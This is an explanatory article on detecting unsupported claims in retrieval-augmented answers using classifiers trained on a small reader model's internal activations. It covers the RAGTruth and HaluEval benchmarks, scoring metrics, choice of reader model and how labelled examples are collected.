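# Detecting unsupported claims with a small language model's internal activations and a simple classifier

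## What the method does and the terms it uses

Many applications give a language model a text to answer from, such as search results, a business record or a news article. When a search step picks the text, engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Supplying a text reduces invention, but the answers still contain claims that the text does not support. One way to detect these claims is to run the text and the answer through a language model, often a small one, and record its internal activations, which are numbers it computes along the way. A simple classifier then turns those numbers into a probability that the answer contains an unsupported claim.

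Activations are a language model's internal numbers, and a probe is a simple classifier trained on them. The generator is the language model that wrote the answer, and the reader model is the one that supplies the activations. Papers also call the reader model an observer, proxy, extractor or analyzer. The generator and reader can be the same model or different ones.

### From an answer to a probability

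*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes a real example in which the question is how to prepare for an ultrasound. According to the source passage, 3D scans work best between weeks 20 and 32 of a pregnancy, and the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The generator advised booking a 3D scan between weeks 20 and 32 "for the best pictures", and human annotators marked those words as a conflict with the source. The passage does support the advice just before them, to wait until week 17 for a scan that shows the baby's sex. A program that only looked for figures missing from the passage would miss this small mistake, because both of its numbers appear there.

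Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, describe a simple version of the detector. To check the ultrasound answer, a program joins the passage, question and answer into one text and gives it to the reader model. The model runs the text through all its layers once, which is called a forward pass, and generates no text. The program takes the model's internal vectors (lists of numbers) for the answer's words at one layer near the middle and averages them. Combining many vectors into one is called pooling, and averaging is the usual way to do it. With Qwen2.5 3B, an open-weight model of three billion parameters, the result is a list of 2,048 numbers. The program rescales these, compresses them to 512 and passes those to the classifier as its features (the numbers it receives as input). The classifier, a logistic regression, then returns the probability that the answer is unsupported.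 A good detector should return a high number for the ultrasound answer, say 0.8, and the application can then hold the answer back or send it to a person.

A single probability for the whole answer doesn't show which sentence is unsupported. *InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores each sentence separately, using an even smaller reader model, Qwen3-0.6B. It computes 476 features per sentence from the model's attention heads and feed-forward layers, and flags an answer if any sentence looks unsupported. The detector could in principle identify the sentence about 3D scans. However, one false alarm is enough to flag the whole answer, and a longer answer has more sentences that could trigger one.

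Someone must first train the classifier on labelled answers. This training does not change the reader model, which is a large part of the method's appeal. Rathmayr and colleagues trained their classifier on 15,090 labelled answers, which took 14 to 50 minutes on one data-center GPU, depending on the reader model.

### Unsupported and false are different things

Niu and colleagues give the example of an answer that says a restaurant takes credit cards when the source does not mention them. The restaurant may well take them, but the claim is still unsupported, and the annotators labelled such claims accordingly. An answer can also be fully supported but wrong if the generator repeats an error from a web page.

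*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines the two standards formally, treating an answer as a set of claims. Under faithfulness, an answer fails if at least one claim does not follow from the reference text. Under factual correctness, it fails if at least one claim contradicts the reference or is a specific factual claim that is untrue. The two standards agree on a correct answer with nothing added, a correct answer with a false detail added, and an answer that contradicts the reference. They disagree when a correct answer includes a true detail that the reference lacks, because that answer fails only under faithfulness.

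Researchers disagree about which of the two to call a "hallucination". Niu and colleagues apply the strict standard because language models often get detailed facts wrong, partly from outdated knowledge, and because RAG applications usually instruct the model not to add facts of its own. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They don't count a true statement as a hallucination just because it is missing from the retrieved text, and they consider catching false claims more important than catching unsupported ones.

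Whether a detector should judge support or truth depends on the application. A lawyer who wants a summary of a contract has no use for true facts from elsewhere, while someone asking a general question may welcome them. A detector can, in principle, judge support from the source and the answer alone, but to judge truth it also needs knowledge of the world, either from the reader model's training or from a further search. The detectors covered here mainly judge support, and "unsupported claim" means a statement that the supplied source does not back up, whether or not it is true. Many papers use "hallucination" for both unsupported and false claims, so two detectors with the same stated purpose may have been trained on quite different labels.

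### Inside the reader model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers and the older Llama-2 7B has 32. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer. In Llama-2 7B, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. A probe on hidden states takes its features from the layers before this step and doesn't use the probabilities.

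Each layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the rule, which in words is:

hidden state after this layer = hidden state after the previous layer + attention output + feed-forward output

This running total is called the residual stream. Every part of the model takes its input from the stream and adds its result back to it.

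The attention output comes from several attention heads working in parallel, 16 per layer in Qwen3-0.6B. For each token, a head assigns weights with a fixed total to that token and all earlier ones, then adds in information from them in proportion to those weights. The feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately. Researchers often treat it as the place where a model stores facts learned in training. Tan and colleagues' 476 features follow from this structure. One feature for each of the 448 heads indicates how far the sentence draws on the source, and one for each of the 28 feed-forward layers indicates how much stored knowledge the model adds.

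Only attention moves information between tokens, so any information about the passage's other range, 24 to 30, in the hidden states of "between 20 and 32 weeks" must have come through attention heads. These heads cannot use later tokens. Because the source comes before the answer, its tokens have the same hidden states whether the answer is faithful or invented, so Rathmayr and colleagues average only over the answer's tokens.

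### The classifiers

The classifier has to find a pattern across hundreds or thousands of features, because no single number in a hidden state obviously stands for "unsupported". Most such classifiers use one of four standard methods, and Tan and colleagues tried all four.

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. With features x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and constant b, the sum is z = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

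A support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between the two classes of training examples. A kernel function allows this boundary to be curved.

A random forest consists of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. Each tree trains on its own random sample of the data, and the forest combines their predictions.

Gradient boosting also uses trees but builds them one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. XGBoost is a widely used program for it.

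### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector has scored ten answers, four of which contain an unsupported claim.

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Score | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

An application that flags every answer that scores 0.5 or higher will flag A to E. Precision is the share of flags that are right, which here is three out of five, or 0.60. Recall is the share of unsupported answers that the detector flags. It flags three out of four and misses G, so recall is 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.67 here.

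Raising the threshold to 0.75 leaves only A and B flagged. Precision rises to 1.00 and recall falls to 0.50, but F1 is 0.67 again, so a detector that flags few claims can have the same F1 as one that flags many.

AUROC is the chance that a random unsupported answer scores higher than a random supported one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. The table has 4 unsupported and 6 supported answers, which make 24 pairs. A and B score higher than all six supported answers, D scores higher than five and G higher than three, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it can be high even when the detector is useless at its chosen threshold. If every score in the table were halved, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but the detector would flag nothing at a threshold of 0.5.

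F1 also depends on the base rate, the share of answers that contain an unsupported claim. The base rate in the table is 40%, so a detector that flagged all ten answers would score an F1 of 0.57. At higher base rates, flagging every answer would score even higher.

### RAGTruth and HaluEval

Most published results for these detectors come from two collections of labelled answers. For one of them, RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues gave 2,965 prompts to six generators and collected 17,790 answers. The prompts cover three tasks: question answering from three retrieved web passages, data-to-text writing that describes a restaurant or bar from a structured record and a few customer reviews, and summarization of a news article. The generators were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Mistral 7B, and three sizes of Llama 2 from Meta. All six date from 2023 and are far less capable than current models.

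Two annotators marked every unsupported stretch of text in each answer, labeling it as either a conflict with the source or baseless information, and as either evident or subtle. They agreed on whether an answer contained unsupported text for 91.8% of answers, and on 78.8% of the marked stretches. A third person reviewed the cases with considerable disagreement. A detector trained on RAGTruth therefore learns from some labels that trained annotators initially disagreed on.

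The usual split is 15,090 answers for training and 2,700 for testing. The test set has 900 answers for each task and 450 from each generator. Of the test answers, 34.9% contain an unsupported claim, compared with 43.1% of the whole collection, so the rate in the training set is roughly 45%.

Those averages combine models and tasks with very different base rates. In the breakdown by Rathmayr and colleagues, the test base rate runs from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral 7B, and from 17.8% to 64.3% by task, with data-to-text writing the highest. A classifier that could only recognise restaurant records could therefore guess the label fairly well. The imbalance also affects F1. When Niu and colleagues prompted GPT-4 Turbo to find unsupported claims, it reached an F1 of 78.3% on data-to-text writing, with 100% recall and 64.3% precision. That precision equals the base rate, so flagging every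 answer would have earned the same F1.

For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) instead had ChatGPT write wrong answers on purpose, 10,000 each for question answering, dialogue and summarization. For a question about which highway gives access to Zilpo Road in Kentucky, the accompanying text supports U.S. Highway 60, and the wrong answer is U.S. Highway 70. ChatGPT wrote two wrong versions of each answer and then picked the more plausible one. Each wrong answer is paired with a correct one, so testers can show a detector either of the two at random, for a base rate of about one half. HaluEval also includes 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses to general requests, and human labellers found hallucinations in 19.5% of them, but the 30,000 deliberately wrong answers are the relevant part here.

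Planted errors are easy to produce in bulk, but they may not resemble the errors that generators make without being asked to. Niu and colleagues warn that the two can differ substantially, which is why they collected natural errors. A high score on HaluEval shows that a detector can find errors that one 2023 model was instructed to make. RAGTruth is the better guide to natural errors, though it covers only three tasks and six ageing generators.

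### Where the idea came from

These detectors descend directly from SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations). In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as the atomic number of hydrogen being 1 (true) or 34 (false). They ran each statement through a language model, took a hidden state at its last word and trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones, always testing on a topic left out of the training. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% with OPT-6.7B and 83% with Llama-2 7B, where guessing would give about 50%. Prompting OPT-6.7B for a verdict, with a few worked examples, never exceeded 57% on any topic. SAPLMA judged whether statements were true without using a source text, which Azaria and Mitchell explicitly distinguished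 from checking an answer against a given passage. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, later found that such classifiers performed close to guessing on unfamiliar data.

Later researchers used a wider range of features. Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2024), in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, trained classifiers on attention and feed-forward activations and reached AUROCs of up to about 0.80, though they were still detecting false answers rather than unsupported ones. ReDeEP, a detector that Sun and colleagues published in 2025, used both kinds of signal to detect claims that a source text doesn't support, on the theory that these appear when the model's stored knowledge overrides the text. SAPLMA and ReDeEP both took their activations from the model that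 generated the answer. Tan and colleagues, and later Rathmayr and colleagues, showed that activations from a separate reader model also work, so the method can be used when the generator's internals are inaccessible.

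## Which model should read the text

A detector can use the activations of the model that generated the text or those of a separate reader model, usually a small open-weight one. Detectors with a separate reader work reasonably well, but it is unknown how much less accurate they are than detectors that use the generator's activations.

### The case for a separate reader

Companies that sell access to closed models such as GPT-4 do not give customers the models' activations, so a detector that needs them cannot check those models' answers. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) also note in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* that an application using several generators would need a separate detector for each, and that running a very large generator again just to check its answers would double the GPU bill.

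A detector trained on one generator's activations also stops working when the generator changes. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 attention heads. For an unsupported word, they computed each head's lookback ratio, the share of its average attention that goes to the source rather than to the answer written so far. The ratios of heads at matching positions in the two models were essentially uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Hidden states have the same problem, since the tenth number in one model's vector doesn't correspond to the tenth number in another's. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained hidden-state probes on five generators and tested them on a sixth, the average AUROC was 0.514, close to guessing. Their own detector, a neural network designed to ignore the order of the heads, reached 0.694. Using a separate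 model to read the text avoids the problem because the activations always come from that model.

The meaning of "unsupported" also suggests that the model reading the text doesn't have to be the one that wrote it, because support is a relation between an answer and a source. The ultrasound answer conflicts with its passage whichever model wrote it, and any model can be given both texts to read. Singh and colleagues infer that any transformer processing a sentence that contradicts its source will show altered attention and rely more on stored knowledge. Tan and colleagues likewise assume that a well-supported answer should draw more on the source than on stored knowledge, whichever model supplies the activations.

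By definition, the two texts contain everything needed to judge support, but a model with 0.6 billion parameters may not be able to judge it, so the conclusion still needs evidence. The argument about stored knowledge is weaker. ReDeEP's theory is that stored knowledge overrides the text in the model that generates the answer, and a separate reader's feed-forward layers had no part in generating it. Those layers may still react to an unsupported claim, but perhaps for some other reason, such as the words being hard to predict.

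### What a separate reader might miss

A generator's activations may contain information about how it arrived at an answer that the finished text doesn't show, such as whether it was close to choosing a different word. In a survey of detection methods in *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) note that uncertainty measures generally need the original generator's probabilities, while some detectors based on hidden states can run on another model. They add that switching models changes the signal, so researchers should not treat the two models' signals as equivalent.

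No published experiment appears to measure the loss by training both kinds of detector on the same source-based answers and labels. Rathmayr and colleagues acknowledge that they did not make this comparison, and point out that two of RAGTruth's six generators are closed. The other four have open weights, so the comparison is possible for 1,800 of the 2,700 test answers.

The closest evidence comes from questions that models answer from memory, without a source text. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the question's hidden states from either that model or another of similar size. Over whole test sets, the other model's hidden states usually worked about as well. However, two models are both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe can succeed by learning which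 questions the other model gets wrong. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics.

Ashuach and colleagues attribute that advantage to each model's retrieval of its own memories. Memory might matter less when the evidence is in a supplied source, but if ReDeEP's theory is right, the generator's own memory could still matter a good deal.

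Other results suggest the loss may be modest. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) combined the information available from a model's output into one detector. Adding hidden states raised AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones.

A larger reader might even make up for lacking access to the internal activations of the model that wrote the text. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, built detectors on Qwen3 models of 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters and on Gemma 3 12B, then tested each detector on all four models' answers to trivia questions. Each detector generally did best on its own model's answers, but it had also been trained only on those answers, so the advantage could come from having learned that model's typical mistakes. Whichever model had written the answers, the detector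 built on Qwen3 32B, the largest model, usually did best.

*Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) describes a different method, which removes unhelpful steps from a model's written reasoning before asking the model how certain it is. Choosing which steps to remove normally requires the model's own activations. Using Qwen3 32B to choose them for two 8B models preserved most of the improvement, but Qwen3 32B is four times their size.

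### The detectors that use one

In *Data-efficient Meta-models for Evaluation of Context-based Questions and Answers in LLMs* (May 2025), Belikova, Polev and colleagues used one model to write the answers and an independent "extractor" model to supply the activations, because a generator's hidden states are sometimes inaccessible. They tested three extractors of 7 to 9 billion parameters on three sets of questions with source texts.

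*A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, July 2025) proposed the same arrangement under the name "observer paradigm". Its detector applies logistic regression to a single hidden state, taken at the full stop that ends the answer. It reached an F1 of 0.99 on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 0.97 on summaries of BBC articles. These scores probably overstate the detector's performance, because a GPT-4.1 model wrote both the supported and the unsupported sentences on instruction. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that this raises the same doubt as HaluEval's planted errors.

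Tan and colleagues followed in October 2025, using a much smaller reader on answers from the closed model GPT-4.1 mini. Singh and colleagues used seven readers in May 2026. All four of these papers had probed a separate model before Rathmayr and colleagues wrote, in October 2026, that they knew of no earlier work that did so. The Rathmayr study does have the most careful tests so far of what happens when the generator changes.

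### How large the reader needs to be

On RAGTruth, the reader model's size makes little difference. Singh and colleagues tested seven readers with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, but their AUROCs ranged only from 0.814 to 0.837. The smallest, Qwen2.5 0.5B, beat four larger models, and the 3B version of Llama 3 slightly outperformed the 8B version. Rathmayr and colleagues' four readers, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, scored between 0.879 and 0.894. In Belikova, Polev and colleagues' comparison, the largest reader, Gemma 2 9B, did worst.

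Rathmayr and colleagues tested their detector on RAGTruth's standard test set, whereas Singh and colleagues appear to have tested theirs on about 2,260 answers from the standard training set. The higher scores in Rathmayr and colleagues' study therefore do not show that their detector is better.

Two details of Singh and colleagues' design may help explain why their seven readers performed similarly. First, some of the features are the same for every reader, including the score of a separate text-only detector and the length of the answer relative to the source. This can't be the whole explanation, because the reader's attention features accounted for most of the importance in their random forest. Second, they trained with sources cut to 1,200 characters, so even a very capable model couldn't check claims against the text that was removed.

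The model's size matters more when checking a claim takes some reasoning. ContraTales, a test set by O'Neill and colleagues, consists of short stories whose last sentence may contradict an earlier fact, as when a bald man goes for a haircut. For Adversarial NLI (ANLI), people wrote statements meant to make language models misjudge whether a passage supports them. The table compares smaller and larger models from the same family.

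| Test | Study | Measure | Smaller reader | Larger reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Singh and colleagues | AUROC | Qwen2.5 0.5B: 0.999 | Qwen2.5 7B: 1.000 |
| RAGTruth | Singh and colleagues | AUROC | Qwen2.5 0.5B: 0.825 | Qwen2.5 7B: 0.835 |
| RAGTruth | Rathmayr and colleagues | AUROC | Qwen2.5 3B: 0.879 | Qwen2.5 14B: 0.894 |
| ANLI | Singh and colleagues | AUROC | Qwen2.5 0.5B: 0.886 | Qwen2.5 7B: 0.938 |
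| ContraTales | O'Neill and colleagues | F1 | Gemma 2 9B: 0.70 | Gemma 2 27B: 0.84 |

The Gemma and Llama readers also improved with size on ANLI, by 0.033 and 0.016. On summarization, the hardest of the three tasks in the RAGTruth average, Rathmayr and colleagues' readers ranged from 0.770 to 0.838, and the 14B model scored highest. A reader of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters is therefore a sensible starting point, but a larger one is also worth testing if the answers involve summaries or inference.

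Training the reader further may be an alternative to using a larger one. O'Neill and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on 1,000 correct ContraTales endings, then fitted a new probe. F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.89, higher than the 27B model's score without this training. (In another of their experiments, the 9B model's starting score was 0.70.) The gain may be partly due to memorisation. ContraTales has 2,000 examples, so if half of them are correct endings, the reader had already trained on every correct ending in the test set.

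### Answers from an unfamiliar generator

RAGTruth's training set includes answers from all six of its generators, so an ordinary test score doesn't show how well a detector works on a new one. Rathmayr and colleagues retrained their classifier without one generator's answers, tested it on that generator, and repeated this for all six. Leaving out a generator also shrinks the training set, so they compared each result with that of a classifier trained on the same number of answers, including some from that generator. Average AUROC was 0.002 to 0.004 higher with the generator left out, depending on the reader model, which is effectively no difference.

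In that test, the classifier had still trained on the test sources with the other five generators' answers, because every RAGTruth source comes with answers from all six generators. Rathmayr and colleagues ran a stricter version that removed those sources from training too. AUROC fell by 0.003 on average, with an interval across the six generators from a loss of 0.018 to a gain of 0.013. They conclude that an unfamiliar generator lowers AUROC by at most about 0.02.

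This is good evidence for these six generators, but they are a narrow group of 2023 models, and a 2026 model could make quite different mistakes. Only Mistral 7B has no close relative among the other five, so most of these tests resemble applying the classifier to a new model from a known family.

The detector's accuracy also depends on which generator it is checking, even when that generator was in the training set. With the 14B reader, AUROC ranged from 0.811 for GPT-4 to 0.916 for Llama-2 13B. The two lowest scores were for the closed models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 (0.824), which can only be checked with a separate reader. These two scores are rough estimates because the test set has fewer than 50 unsupported answers from each model.

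Singh and colleagues also publish a table of AUROCs by generator, but it provides no information about generators. Their processed data did not record which model wrote each answer, so they divided the test answers into six synthetic groups of 377 and gave each group a generator's name. They cite the table as evidence that their features do not depend on the generator.

Tan and colleagues trained on answers from Qwen3-0.6B and tested on answers from a different generator, GPT-4.1 mini. F1 was 0.754 on the GPT-4.1 mini answers, compared with 0.747 on Qwen3's own. The similarity is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the two sets contain different answers and the judges that labelled them only partly overlapped.

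### Asking the reader outright

The reader is a language model, so a simpler detector would ask it whether the answer is supported. Rathmayr and colleagues tried this with all four of their readers, using the probability of the reply "Yes" as the score for an unsupported answer. They used a single prompt and didn't adjust it for any model. AUROC was between 0.418 and 0.728, compared with 0.879 to 0.894 for classifiers trained on the same models' hidden states. Among the Qwen models, AUROC from prompting rose with size from 0.661 to 0.728. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest AUROC, 0.418, which is worse than guessing and suggests that the prompt didn't suit it. Rathmayr and colleagues describe the prompting results as lower bounds.

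Tan and colleagues found a similar gap with Qwen3-0.6B. On GPT-4.1 mini's answers, the model had an F1 of 0.448 when asked outright, against 0.754 for the classifier that used its activations. But the prompted model was actually right more often when it flagged an answer:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking Qwen3-0.6B | 0.788 | 0.313 | 0.448 |
| Classifier on its activations | 0.629 | 0.940 | 0.754 |

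The published percentages imply that the test set had 83 unsupported answers. The prompted model flagged 33 answers, 26 of them correctly, while the classifier flagged 124, 78 of them correctly. Some of the difference in F1 therefore comes from how readily each method flags an answer. Tan and colleagues do not report AUROC, which would have shown how much.

The pattern also appears outside source checking. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a large model, DeepSeek-V3, grade solutions to mathematics and science problems, then tried to predict its grades with small models. Classifiers on the small models' activations predicted the grades much more accurately than the same models did when prompted. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that judging an answer takes less capacity than writing one, so a small model may represent a judgement that it can't reliably express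 in words.

That may be true, but these experiments can't establish it, because the classifiers were trained on labelled examples and the prompted models were given none. Rathmayr and colleagues' classifier could learn what RAGTruth's annotators count as unsupported and how the base rate differs between tasks. The prompt included neither. The gap of at least 0.166 in AUROC therefore combines the effect of using activations with the effect of training.

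Two of their other results suggest that training on labelled examples accounts for much of the probes' advantage over the prompted models. First, they fitted probes to labels for a different task, whether a model had answered a question correctly without a source. These probes scored 0.642 to 0.723 on RAGTruth, about the same as the prompted Qwen models, although they also differed from the main probes in a few other ways. Second, a text-only detector trained on RAGTruth's labels reached 0.864, only 0.015 to 0.030 below the main probes. A fairer experiment would train the reader to answer "Yes" or "No" on the same labelled examples, and compare its verdicts with those of a classifier trained on its activations.

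## Collecting labelled examples and splitting them

If labelled examples account for much of a probe's accuracy, choosing them matters at least as much as choosing the reader model. A developer must decide what to label, who or what will label it, how many examples to collect and which to hold back for testing.

### Tokens, sentences or whole answers

RAGTruth's annotators marked the exact words that lacked support, so every token has a label. A classifier trained on token labels could highlight "between 20 and 32 weeks" in the ultrasound answer. One trained on sentence labels could only flag the whole sentence about 3D scans, and one trained on answer labels could only flag the whole answer.

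Fine-grained labels are easy to convert into coarse ones, because an answer counts as unsupported if any part of it is. Rathmayr and colleagues converted RAGTruth's marked words into one label per answer this way. The conversion loses a lot of information, since an answer with one wrong date gets the same label as an answer that is mostly invented. It also makes long answers more likely to count as unsupported.

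Turning coarse labels into finer ones takes guesswork. HalluRAG, a set of answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, has labels only for whole sentences. According to *LUMINA* (2025), GPT-4o assigned these labels and people verified them. *CORTEX* (2026) converted them to token labels by marking every token in an unsupported sentence as unsupported. In the ultrasound answer, that rule would also mark "schedule the appointment", which is not part of the mistake.

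Labelling whole answers is enough for an application that only has to release an answer or hold it back. If the application shows users where the problem is, labelling each sentence is a reasonable compromise, because a sentence usually makes a claim that someone can check.

### Labels from people

Niu and colleagues hired annotators with degrees in English, communications or related fields and paid them $25 an hour. The annotators needed rules for many borderline cases. For example, some fields in the restaurant records are empty, and generators often treated an empty field as a "no". The annotators labelled those claims as unsupported. Extra tags identify these cases and facts that may be true but are missing from the source, so a developer with a different standard can change the labels without starting again.

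Even careful annotators miss errors. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier re-annotation of 408 RAGTruth answers that raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. Yu, Zhang and colleagues then rechecked 2,675 answers, nearly the whole test set. A language model's labels differed from the original ones on 1,546 answers, and two of the authors reviewed each of these. The recheck found 1.68 times as many cases of unsupported text as the original annotation. The tenfold increase in the smaller set probably reflects a stricter standard as well as missed errors, because the original annotators usually agreed with each other. Whatever the cause, a high score on RAGTruth partly measures agreement with one group's idea of what counts as unsupported.

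Long sources make labelling harder. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a dataset whose sources average 9,300 characters, compared with 1,300 for RAGTruth's question-answering task. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and when two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore collected up to six labels for each item and used the majority label.

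### Labels from models

Language models can label answers much more cheaply than human annotators. On TRIVIA+, a commercial model judged whether answers were supported with 74.9% accuracy, close to the 77% for a single annotator, although the annotators labelled sentences and the model judged whole answers. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used Qwen2.5 32B to mark unsupported text in answers from generators that RAGTruth doesn't cover. In the sample they checked, most marks were right. The main error was marking text that the source supported, and clear misses were rare.

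Comparing each answer with a reference answer takes even less work. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) counted an answer as supported if it contained the reference answer or closely resembled it. Suppose the question is when a bridge opened and the reference answer is 1932. The answer "1932, after eight years of construction" would pass even if the passage never mentioned the eight years. The researchers also had Mistral 7B judge whether the passage supported each answer. The two methods disagreed disproportionately on answers that were close to the reference but went beyond the passage, the cases a support detector most needs to learn. The researchers trained their probes on Mistral's labels.

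Wrong training labels seem to do only moderate damage. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B as a detector and tested it on human-verified labels. Its F1 fell from 0.663 with clean training labels to between 0.631 and 0.638 when 15% of them were wrong, and random errors did about as much harm as realistic human ones. Training on the commercial model's labels gave an F1 of 0.643. A probe might react differently to wrong labels.

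Wrong labels in the test set can be much more misleading. Chen and colleagues also tested a language model prompted with three worked examples. Its F1 was 0.692 against human-verified labels but 0.929 against labels from another prompted language model, presumably because the two models made many of the same mistakes. A developer who can get only a few human labels should therefore use them for testing.

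### False answers written on purpose

A developer can also skip labelling by asking a model to write false answers, as in HaluEval. This sets the labels in advance, but they aren't always right. Chen and colleagues point out that the model may fail to write a false answer when asked, and that the supposedly correct answers may contain unintended errors.

Errors that models write deliberately, like those in HaluEval, are much easier to detect than natural ones, partly because of flaws in how the models wrote them. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned detector reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, compared with 0.671 on RAGTruth's questions and 0.663 on TRIVIA+. Deliberate errors are therefore mainly useful for checking that the software works.

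### How InterpDetect got its labels

Tan and colleagues used only machine labels for InterpDetect. They took 3,000 questions about the financial reports of large American companies and had Qwen3-0.6B answer them. LettuceDetect, a text-only detector trained on RAGTruth, marked the unsupported words in each answer. Two language models, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b, then judged whether the answer as a whole was supported. Tan and colleagues kept an answer if at least one of these models agreed with LettuceDetect. This left 1,852 answers containing 7,799 sentences, of which 4,406 were labelled supported and 3,393 unsupported.

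The 1,148 discarded answers, 38% of the total, are a reason for caution. An answer failed the vote only if both language models disagreed with LettuceDetect, so both disagreed with it on more than a third of the answers, unless some were discarded for other reasons. Discarding disputed answers probably also left a set that is easier to classify than the answers a deployed detector would see.

A second problem is that the models voted on whole answers, whereas the classifier trained on sentences. A vote that an answer is supported covers every sentence in it, but a vote that it is unsupported only confirms an error somewhere. Suppose LettuceDetect marks the second sentence of an answer, but the real error is in the fourth. Both models would correctly classify the answer as unsupported, and the classifier would train on wrong labels for both sentences.

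Tan and colleagues suspect that some of LettuceDetect's marks are false alarms, and acknowledge that they didn't remove low-confidence marks. Their published example suggests that doing so could also remove correct marks. In that example, the answer calculates a growth rate by dividing −2,161 by 10,327 and gives the result as "approximately −20.7%", but the correct result is −20.9%. LettuceDetect marked the formula with a confidence of 0.80 and the incorrect figure, 20.7, with a confidence of only 0.58.

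Tan and colleagues don't explain how they turned LettuceDetect's marks into sentence labels, and they report no human check of those labels. In the example above, the two marks start at characters 673 and 730 of the answer, but the last sentence ends at character 663. Either the positions refer to different versions of the text or the example contains a mistake.

LettuceDetect may also miss unsupported text more often than it marks supported text by mistake. On the corrected RAGTruth labels, Yu and colleagues found that 72.7% of the text it marked was unsupported, but that it marked only 29.4% of all unsupported text. The balance could differ for financial reports, which are unlike anything in RAGTruth.

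### How many examples to collect

Belikova and colleagues trained detectors on 50 to 1,000 labelled answers. People labelled the RAGTruth answers, and GPT-4 labelled the EManual and ExpertQA answers. The table shows AUROC on the standard test sets.

| Training answers | RAGTruth questions | EManual | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.660 | 0.525 | 0.694 |
| 100 | 0.657 | 0.557 | 0.729 |
| 250 | 0.737 | 0.590 | 0.765 |
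| 500 | 0.766 | 0.605 | 0.781 |
| 750 | – | 0.606 | 0.796 |
| 1,000 | – | 0.643 | 0.799 |

In Belikova and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose sharply up to 250 examples and more slowly after that. They conclude that it levels off, but AUROC on RAGTruth rose by 0.029 between 250 and 500 examples, and on EManual it rose by 0.037 between 750 and 1,000. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 answers from all three RAGTruth tasks and scored 0.858 to 0.870 on RAGTruth's questions, although their method also differs in other ways. About 250 examples should be enough to find out whether a detector is worth building, but more will probably improve it.

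The number of unsupported answers matters as well as the total. Belikova and colleagues set aside a fifth of each training set for validation, leaving 40 answers to train their smallest detector. At RAGTruth's average base rate of 29% for questions, only about 12 of those would be unsupported. A better generator produces fewer unsupported answers, so a developer needs a larger sample. At GPT-4's rate of 9.3%, it would take about 130 answers to collect 12 unsupported ones.

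The same applies to test sets. RAGTruth's test set has only 42 unsupported answers from GPT-4. When Rathmayr and colleagues combined their probe with LettuceDetect, the 95% confidence interval for AUROC on GPT-4's answers ran from 0.807 to 0.930.

### Which examples to collect

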